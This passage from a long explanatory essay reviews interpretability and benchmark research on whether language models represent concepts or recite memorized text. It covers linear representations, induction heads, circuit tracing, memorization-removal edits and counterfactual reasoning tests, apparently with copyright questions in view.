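Lee and colleagues list further exceptions to the strong form. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models place numbers on a spiral, which combines a line with circles. The position along the line records the number's rough size. The circles record other properties. One repeats every 10 numbers, for example, so 27 and 37 share a position on it because they have the same last digit. Csordás and others (2024) studied a gated recurrent unit, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a single vector forward. It recorded a token's position in the sequence by the size of a vector, so different positions formed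 layers like those of an onion.

A plain sum of concepts also loses their order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that adding up the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 gives the same result as adding up those for 2, 7 and 1. Similarly, "the linguist will see the chef" would have the same activation as "the chef will see the linguist". They propose that models combine each item with its role, for example by multiplying a vector for "linguist" with a vector for "subject", and then add up the products. Representations built this way reproduced more than 60 percent of the variation in the activations of three large language models, for short sentences with a fixed structure. A model needs something of this kind to represent who did what to whom, and certainly to reproduce a passage word for word.

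### The effect of frequency

The finding that models have directions mainly for relations whose words often occur together rests on a specific test. The relation between a country and its capital is linear if one matrix W and one vector b can convert the activation for any country into the activation for its capital:

h(capital) ≈ W · h(country) + b

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo and others fitted such formulas to factual relations in two models, OLMo-1B and GPT-J. They also counted how often the two terms of each relation appeared together in the models' training data. Once the average count for a relation passed a certain threshold, a good linear formula was very likely to exist. This held even early in OLMo's training, so the amount of training seems to matter less than how many times the terms have appeared together in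 the data up to that point.

According to Lee and colleagues, earlier research found that models had learned how countries relate to their capitals and how companies relate to their chief executives. Models had learned both relations well, but only the first was linear. A model can therefore know a fact without representing it linearly. The second relation is no less abstract than the first, so a linear formula is a poor measure of abstraction.

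These results fit the word2vec findings about counts of neighboring words, and they give some support to the view that linear structure summarizes the statistics of text. But a summary can still be general. One formula has to work for every country, so it is more than a list of memorized pairs. Lee and colleagues also caution that nobody has yet shown that frequency causes the linear structure rather than just accompanying it.

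### Finding a concept and showing that a model uses it

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. GPT-2 arranges days and months on circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, no better than guessing. A probe can also pick up something merely correlated with the property. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were more often about men, a probe for French might partly detect whether a text is about men.

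Changing the activations is a better test, but even this can leave the model's method unclear. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds six to eight, August's number, to get 14, and a later layer converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle, which would suggest that it moves six steps around the circle.

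To show this, they copied the part of the activation that carried the result of a month question into an addition problem. In more than 60 percent of cases the model produced the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never produced a month. When they instead copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but at that position the answer's circle appears only in layers 22 to 25.

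This undermines the conclusion of Engels and colleagues that the circle is the basic unit of the calculation, at least for this model. It does not contradict their experiments, because changing the day on the circle changed the input to the calculation. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in that part of the layer. The same neurons handle months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which is arguably better evidence of an abstract procedure than the circle was.

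Steering is unreliable for other reasons. The steering vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations on examples that show a behavior and on examples that don't. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied this method to Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the model's behavior and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied a lot from one question to another and was unreliable for many behaviors. Earlier studies he cites found that steering sometimes pushed the model the wrong way.

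Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict when steering will succeed. They divided the squared distance between the two group averages by the total spread within the groups:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the steering vector, and the two terms in the denominator measure how much the activations vary within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked, so steering succeeds mostly where the examples already form two well-separated groups.

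Researchers have proposed two explanations for the failures. Braun thinks many behaviors have no single direction, so a straight line approximates them badly. In support, he found that different styles of prompt produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Bhattarai and Alhanai think the examples may fail to reveal a direction that does exist. In simulated data with a known direction, they found a correlation of 0.91 between the ratio and how closely the steering vector matched that direction. But they built the simulation assuming that the concept is a direction, so their result can't show whether real concepts are. Both explanations may be right for different behaviors, and under either one, a failure to steer is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

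### What would count against the hypothesis?

The circle of days refutes the strong form, but Lee and colleagues argued in September 2026 that hardly anything could refute the weak one. If the claim is only that a model represents some concepts as directions, a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that this concept was not one of them. New models also keep replacing old ones, and a result for one need not hold for the next. Lee and colleagues want researchers to tie each claim to a particular setting and to state whether they mean that a probe can read the concept or that the model uses it. For example, an experiment could have refuted the claim that OthelloGPT uses a direction for "mine" to predict legal moves.

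This seems right, but many studies cite the hypothesis to justify using linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. If we can infer little about other concepts or layers from evidence about one concept in one layer, researchers have to test the assumption in each of those studies.

In the same month, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argued in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A concept may be a step from one activation to another (a steering vector), a probe that reads activations, one term in a sum of many, or a subspace such as a plane. If we double one coordinate of every activation, a steering vector must double in that coordinate to have the same effect, while a probe must halve in it to give the same reading. Evidence that a probe works is therefore not automatically evidence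 for a steering vector, even if both are lists of the same length.

Yao and colleagues count the days of the week as linear in the last of these senses, because the days form a circle, which lies in a plane defined by two directions. Engels and colleagues agree, and say they dispute only the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. Much of the apparent disagreement about the hypothesis is therefore about which version is meant.

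The shape of a representation matters less to whether models work with ideas than this debate might suggest. A circle represents the week better than a straight line, because a line has no place for the step from Sunday to Monday. Someone who thinks that models learn concepts can therefore drop the strong form of the claim that concepts are directions without giving up much. It is harder to show that a model uses the same representation for texts that share a meaning but none of their wording.

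## Separate routes for copying meaning and copying words

Experiments suggest that language models rely on partly separate machinery for working with meaning and repeating text. Researchers disabled small parts of models or deleted some of their weights. Some of the damaged models could no longer repeat a string of nonsense but could still translate a list of words. Others lost most of their ability to recite training text but could still solve logic problems. However, "meaning" in these experiments is often the meaning of a single word, which is much narrower than what copyright law calls an idea.

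### How an attention head copies a word

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. At each token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far, and the weights add up to one. It then adds this to the current token's activation:

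output = Σⱼ aⱼ · O V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation of token j and aⱼ is the weight the head gives it. The weights aⱼ change with the text. Training fixes the matrices V and O, which determine what kind of information the head passes on.

Researchers had known since 2021 that some heads copy text one token at a time. The model receives the bird name "waxwing" as three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the name has already appeared in the text, and "w" has just appeared again. An earlier head has added information about the preceding token to each token's activation. A token induction head can therefore give most of its weight to "ax", the token that followed "w" last time, and make "ax" more likely to come next. At the next step it does the same for "wing". This works equally well on gibberish because it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

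Copying token by token doesn't work for translation. "Pommes de terre" and "potatoes" have different numbers of tokens, so their tokens don't match up one to one. Feucht and colleagues found that models also have concept induction heads, which copy a word as a unit. These heads attend mostly to the word's last token, because earlier layers tend to gather the whole word's meaning there. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it reads as the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its token induction heads attend to "window" and its concept induction heads attend to "ane".

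Psychologists have a similar theory of reading, in which people can either sound out a word's letters or go straight to its meaning. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school", apparently because he could no longer sound out the letters but still understood the meaning.

### Finding the two kinds of head

To find concept heads, the researchers looked for heads that carry more of a word than its next token. They gave the model a string of random tokens ending in a name, then the same random tokens followed by only the first token of the name. If the name is "waxwing", the prompt ends in "w" and the model should continue with "ax". They also prepared a corrupted prompt with different tokens in its first half, so the name never appeared and the model was unlikely to write "ax".

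They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the token just before the final "w", and pasted it into the same place in the corrupted one. At that point the model is about to predict "w", and "ax" is still two steps away. If the pasted output nevertheless makes "ax" more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole name. A head's concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names:

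score = average of [ P(second token | head's output pasted in) − P(second token | corrupted prompt) ]

To find token heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of names and measured each head's effect on the next token. The rankings of token heads and concept heads had little overlap. The researchers also checked whether any head helped with random tokens two steps ahead. Some did, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as for names, so the concept heads aren't simply copying longer strings.

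The two types of head overlap somewhat. One head in Llama-2-7B ranks third for token copying but also attends to the ends of words. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads began training as token heads.

### What each ablation did

Disabling part of a model to see what it can no longer do is called ablation. Feucht and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their outputs with the average of those outputs over unrelated documents. The model then had to continue a list of words that matched an earlier list of ten, for example by translating each word into English or by giving its opposite. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

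| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Model fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Putting words in capitals | Little effect | Little effect |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation because either route is enough for it. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. In the fourth model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling concept heads also hurt performance most on tasks about meaning, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with meaning too.

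The researchers asked Llama-2-7B to copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* in which the narrator has reread his comments on a poem "not without pleasure". With 32 token heads disabled, about 3 percent of the model's attention heads, it paraphrased the sentence. It left out "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and rearranged the ending. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short piece of Python code, replaced a four-line loop with a one-line expression that does the same thing.

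The concept route can also copy protected material, though less exactly than the token route. The damaged model's paraphrase of Nabokov still contains the "opalescent light" and the "fiery orb", which are surely expression rather than ideas. Translation depends on the concept heads, and copyright law reserves the right to translate a work to its author.

### The same concept in several languages

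Feucht and colleagues also tested whether concept heads pass on meaning independently of language. They gave Llama-2-7B a prompt asking it to translate the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and saved the outputs of the top 80 concept heads. When they pasted these outputs into a prompt asking it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model wrote the Chinese for "child". Pasting in the outputs of a separate group, called function vector heads, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

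*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The researchers use a method from a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a network to replace the layers that sit between the attention heads and process each token separately. The replacement uses 30 million features, which are much like the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, to describe what those layers do. The researchers then trace how the active features influence one another, from the words of a particular prompt to the model's answer. The resulting graph describes the replacement and not Claude, so they test it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

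Researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym in the language of the question. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked across languages, as did changing only the language features. However, the researchers had to make the synonym features six times as strong as normal, so the model was not working under natural conditions.

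Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs with their translations. In the middle layers, a paragraph and its translation shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did, and the overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The first and last layers were much more specific to each language. The shared features also connected more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

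The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even then, the graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the attention weights as given and can't explain them, which matters here because the step from "small" to "large" seems to depend on attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

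Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because evidence that Claude works with concepts rather than stored sentences would help its defense against Concord. This doesn't justify dismissing the experiments, but it makes independent confirmation more important. Feucht and colleagues at Northeastern University provide that confirmation for shared concepts. They used models that anyone can download and reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

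### Word arithmetic through a lens

The two kinds of head also help explain why word arithmetic often fails on a large model's activations. An activation for "boat" reflects what a boat is, and also that the word is a singular English noun starting with "b". Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that this extra information interfered with the arithmetic.

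They therefore used the concept heads as a filter. The product O V determines what a head extracts from an activation, so they added up these products for the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B:

L = Σ O V

Multiplying an activation by this "concept lens" should keep mainly the word's meaning, which is what those heads would pass on. The researchers put each word at the end of a short phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and took the activation of its last token. They then checked, for example, whether Athens − Greece + China came closest to Beijing. The arithmetic was right 80 percent of the time with the lens, compared with 47 percent on raw activations.

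The test is easier than the original one for word2vec in one respect, because the program chose only among the words used for that relation, not a whole vocabulary. But the test also seems to have allowed the question words as answers, since many of the errors were question words. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on excluding those words, the rule that had inflated word2vec's scores.

A "token lens", built from the top 80 token heads, did better on changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both lenses could make nouns plural, which changes meaning as well as spelling, but only the token lens worked for verbs, such as "search" to "searches". Neither should work for opposites, because a single step that led both from "possible" to "impossible" and back would have to be zero.

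Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and some relations that seem easy, such as "code" to "coding", still did worse than capital cities. Even so, the results suggest that a model can hold fairly regular information about meaning that simple arithmetic on its activations does not reveal.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, so it does more than work out the next word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and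 Claude ended the next line with that word 70 percent of the time.

The changed lines are better evidence of composition than the early activity, because Claude wrote new wording to fit a word the researchers had chosen. A model reciting a poem might also represent the last word of a line early. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed them or because Claude doesn't always plan.

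Smaller models seem to plan ahead much less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if it represented a later word and that representation shaped the words leading up to it. The largest model passed a simple version of this test. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it already represented "accountant", and disabling the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

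Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen had a model write 985 new opening lines to avoid couplets the models had memorized. Changing the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than the original words did. These models apparently track the rhyming sound and choose a matching word near the end of the line.

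Ameisen works at Anthropic and was also an author of the original study. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the claim independently on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced everything the model computed at the line break with what it computed for a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. Jacopin thinks his result limits the finding to larger models and doesn't refute it. He also points out that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the original experiment from start to finish, because Claude and the replacement network are proprietary.

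### Reciting text that is not in the prompt

The experiments on induction heads test copying from the prompt. Like ChatGPT's repetition of the *Star Trek* monologue, they don't show what a model's weights store. Copyright suits over memorization concern text the user did not supply. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether disabling token heads stops a model from reciting a memorized book. It might not, since a token head can only copy text that has already appeared in the context.

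Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, examined recitation in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Their method depends on the loss and its curvature. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the curvature is roughly how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

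For a single memorized text, the curvature is high in some directions because small changes to the weights destroy an exact copy. But when the curvature is averaged over many texts, it is much lower in directions that only one text uses than in directions that many texts use. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized text and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second.

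Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of text. They split each weight matrix W into simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

Each component responds to one pattern vⱼ in the incoming activation and produces one pattern uᵢ in the output. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly vⱼ occurs in ordinary text and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to uᵢ. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, they edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, in the parts that process each token separately, and did not edit the attention heads.

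Given 64 tokens of a training passage it could recite, the model reproduced the next 48 exactly for 99.9 percent of passages before the curvature edit and 3.4 percent after it. On famous historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. An older method, which learns what to remove from examples of memorized text, did nearly as well on the training passages but left 60 percent of the quotations intact. The curvature edit thus worked on text that nobody had singled out for removal, which suggests that much recitation depends on the same kind of component.

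The damage to other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Math that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit impaired recall of rare kinds of fact the most. Accuracy on who runs which company dropped by 78 percent, while accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether arithmetic got worse because the model had memorized sums or because exact calculation needs its own specialized components.

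Copyright law protects a book's expression but not its facts or ideas. The edit doesn't follow that distinction, because in this model recalling facts depended more on the deleted components than logical reasoning did. A developer who used the method to remove protected text would therefore also remove some knowledge that anyone may use.

The edit may not remove memorized text completely. Shifting the prompts doubled the average length of the exact matches, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and the researchers expect that further training could bring some of the memorized text back. The edit also made ordinary text somewhat harder for the model to predict. A simpler edit, which selected components of the weight matrices by size instead of curvature, reduced recitation by about as much.

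### One direction for reasoning and recall?

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neater division, in which reasoning and recall lie at opposite ends of a single direction in a model's activations. The researchers studied four families of models and computed the direction like a steering vector, from questions that need reasoning, such as math problems, and questions that need memory, such as naming a country's capital. In LLaMA3-8B, a question's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning it needed. Adding the direction improved answers to reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved answers to memory questions.

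*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same when a model receives more training. In a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, one direction separated 200 math problems from 200 trivia questions of similar length with 99.75 percent accuracy. In a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning on math, a single direction still separated the two groups, but it was a different one. Its cosine with the original direction, averaged over the layers, was only about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change.

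The direction may also partly record the topic, which would make the near-perfect separation less impressive. Math problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, and a classifier that saw only which words each question contained, not the model's activations, got 96 percent right. Nabi did not change any activations to see whether the model uses the direction. He avoids calling factual recall "memorization", since a model can also answer a factual question by reasoning.

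Neither study measured verbatim copying. By "memorization", Hong and colleagues mean that a model solves a familiar problem but fails on a modified version of it. A model could fail in that way without being able to recite a single page. Researchers can test for this kind of memorization by changing the problem and checking whether the answers are still right, which doesn't require access to the model's activations or weights.

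## Tests that change the wording or the rules of a task

A useful test changes the wording or rules of a familiar task but keeps the underlying idea the same. Someone who understands addition can add unfamiliar numbers and, with a little care, count in a different base. Such changes should make little difference to a model that applies the idea, but should lower the accuracy of one that repeats answers common in its training text. Models have usually done worse on altered tasks, but far better than a program that could only recite, and the strongest recent models lose little accuracy on many of them.

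### New rules for old tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks and tested four models, including GPT-4, on the altered versions. One was addition in base 9, where we carry at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so we write 3, carry 1 and get 63. The procedure is otherwise the same, but a model that repeats the memorized base-10 sum gets the wrong answer.

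A model could also fail because it had not understood the instruction. The researchers therefore added simple comprehension checks, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90 percent of these right but only 39 percent of the sums, compared with 98 percent of sums in base 10. Some of its other results, when told to think step by step, were:

| Task | Change to the rules | Usual rules | Altered rules |
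|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Locating objects by compass direction | North and south swapped | 98% | 71% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows a new rule | 100% | 61% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | Melody moved to another key | 64% | 45% |
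| Predicting the result of a Python program | Lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% |

The chess score is close to what guessing would produce, since half the openings were legal. But guessing would not get 39 percent of two-digit sums right, so GPT-4 had some general method for addition. It did best in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, and worst in base 9. When the researchers put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88 percent. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from a strong habit of working in base 10 rather than a complete inability to use other bases.

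The altered tasks may also be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 requires an extra digit, and that a musician may name a note in a new key by first recalling it in the old one and transposing it. They hypothesize that people could do the altered tasks if they had enough time.

Later models do much better on ordinary versions of such tasks, though some still do much worse when conditions are unusual. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right 99 percent of the time when predicting what programs would do. But when researchers changed the inputs so that the programs would crash, it predicted an error in only 15 percent of cases, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano did so in 73 percent. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested a model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, on premises that contradicted known facts. Its accuracy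 was 41 percent, compared with 75 percent on a similar set without the contradictions.

### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

In one letter-string analogy, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people answer "ijkm". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved most kinds of these analogies better than the average student they tested, and concluded that the model had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

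Critics replied that the alphabet appears many times in the model's training data. *Response* (2023), a commentary by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, used an alphabet in random order. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell moved between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols. In one of their alphabets, "b" and "u" trade places, so the letter after "t" is "b". Replacing the last letter of "qrst" with the next one in the alphabet should then give "qrsb", and a model that answers "qrsu" has followed the ordinary alphabet.

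On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent across all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-3 averaged 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent, and both did much worse on the altered alphabets. The gap between people and the models was smaller on harder problems, because people did badly too. With three complications at once, such as a reversed target string with irrelevant letters mixed in, people got 26 percent right and GPT-4 got 20 percent.

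Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the errors with scrambled alphabets to poor counting. To use a scrambled alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. A newly scrambled alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 had not memorized the answers from the published problems.

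This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, but weaker evidence that counting was the only obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer. The version with code could reason step by step, which may account for part of the improvement.

Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that counting doesn't obviously explain. In a digit matrix, the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid, which Webb and colleagues had always put in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, even though it could say where the gap was. People's accuracy rose from 72 to 77 percent. Perhaps GPT-4 did well on the original layout partly because the last cell is also where the text would naturally continue. But replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its accuracy, which is hard to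 explain if it was relying on memorized number patterns.

Some reasoning models of early 2025 still found analogies difficult. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested models on text versions of the picture grids in IQ tests. When the grids had longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the pictures showed, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 87 to 17 percent and that of DeepSeek R1 from 81 to 23 percent. These changes made the problems harder as well as less familiar, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the models were reciting text.

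### School mathematics with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Most did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma2-9B, for example, fell from 87 to 79 percent, which could mean that the original problems had been in its training data. But GPT-4o scored 95 percent on both.

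Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 63 percent and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to 77 percent. The researchers suggested that models imitate solution steps from their training data and are not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

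That conclusion was too strong. Chance alone could produce the variation between sets of questions that Mirzadeh and colleagues treated as a sign of fragility. The best and worst of Gemma2-9B's 50 scores were more than 12 points apart. If a model has an independent 79 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score will have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically differ by more than 12 points. The researchers also acknowledge that the drops from the original problems aren't statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

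The irrelevant clauses are better evidence, because they caused much larger drops. But a careful reader may also wonder why a question mentions small kiwis, and Mirzadeh and colleagues only assume that a student who understood the mathematics would answer consistently. Newer models do better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distracting context to the same 100 problems. GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed, but the performance of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

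*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of problems from AIME, a much harder competition, in 13 ways. Scores fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by far more for models with downloadable weights. Some of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Gemini scored 99 percent when the text ran along a winding horizontal path and 65 percent when the same text ran vertically. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52 percent, but it refused most of the prompts that required manipulating symbols, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model can solve the problem.

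Problems that closely resemble famous ones test for recitation more directly, because a model that recites will give the famous answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of elementary-school problems, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60 percent. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models solved well-known puzzles but tended to fail on versions that researchers had made trivially easy, so greater difficulty can't explain the failures. The models could solve problems with the same logic when the description was different, which suggests that the familiar wording triggered the familiar solution.

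A model can also pass a test by using shortcuts, clues that give away the answer without the full meaning. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied language tests on which models keep much of their accuracy even after researchers remove every noun or shuffle the words. They found no link between how well accuracy held up and how much of a test had appeared in the training data. After getting similar results on 368 newly written items, they concluded that the tests contain shortcuts. A stable score is therefore evidence of understanding only if the change to the test leaves the problem intact and removes the easy clues.

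### Tracing answers to training documents

Altered tasks reveal what a model relies on only indirectly. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead estimated which training documents had contributed to particular answers. The exact method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers used an approximation called an influence function:

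influence(x) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is a document, θ stands for the model's weights, and f is the log-probability of the answer. ∇L describes how the model's error on the document changes with the weights, and H is the curvature of the training loss. The formula estimates how giving the document slightly more importance in training would shift the weights, and how that shift would change the probability of the answer.

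The researchers applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by influence for each of 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. In the 500 most influential documents for each question, they found the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions and 7 percent of the mathematical ones for the smaller model, and 30 percent and zero for the larger model. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to a step, so a lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain the low mathematical figures.

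For mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed a procedure instead. Some questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. In the larger model, documents that gave the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), in mathematical notation or code, ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Individual documents usually mattered less for mathematical answers than for factual ones.

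Even when the model recalled a fact, it did not necessarily copy anyone's wording. The documents that influenced its factual answers often stated the fact in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, while the model answered in English.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the documents they found were so relevant. They studied only three kinds of mathematical question, chosen because the models could answer them reliably, and they left out the effect of later fine-tuning. They also accept that models sometimes retrieve answers that appeared often enough in the training data. Their result therefore shows only that a model can learn a method from many texts.

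### Mathematics that nobody had written down

When a model proves a new mathematical result, it can't be reproducing the proof from its training data, because the proof didn't exist before. Two results from 2026 are particularly clear examples.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that for any ε > 0, however small, the number of pairs can't exceed n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and say that the model generated its mathematics "in one shot". Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that the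 mathematician Will Sawin then gave an explicit figure, a constant times n^1.014114 pairs.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later attempt by a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents without internet access. Over 15 rounds, they arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. Unless that solution was in Gemini's training data, this suggests that the discovery did not depend on a peculiarity of one model.

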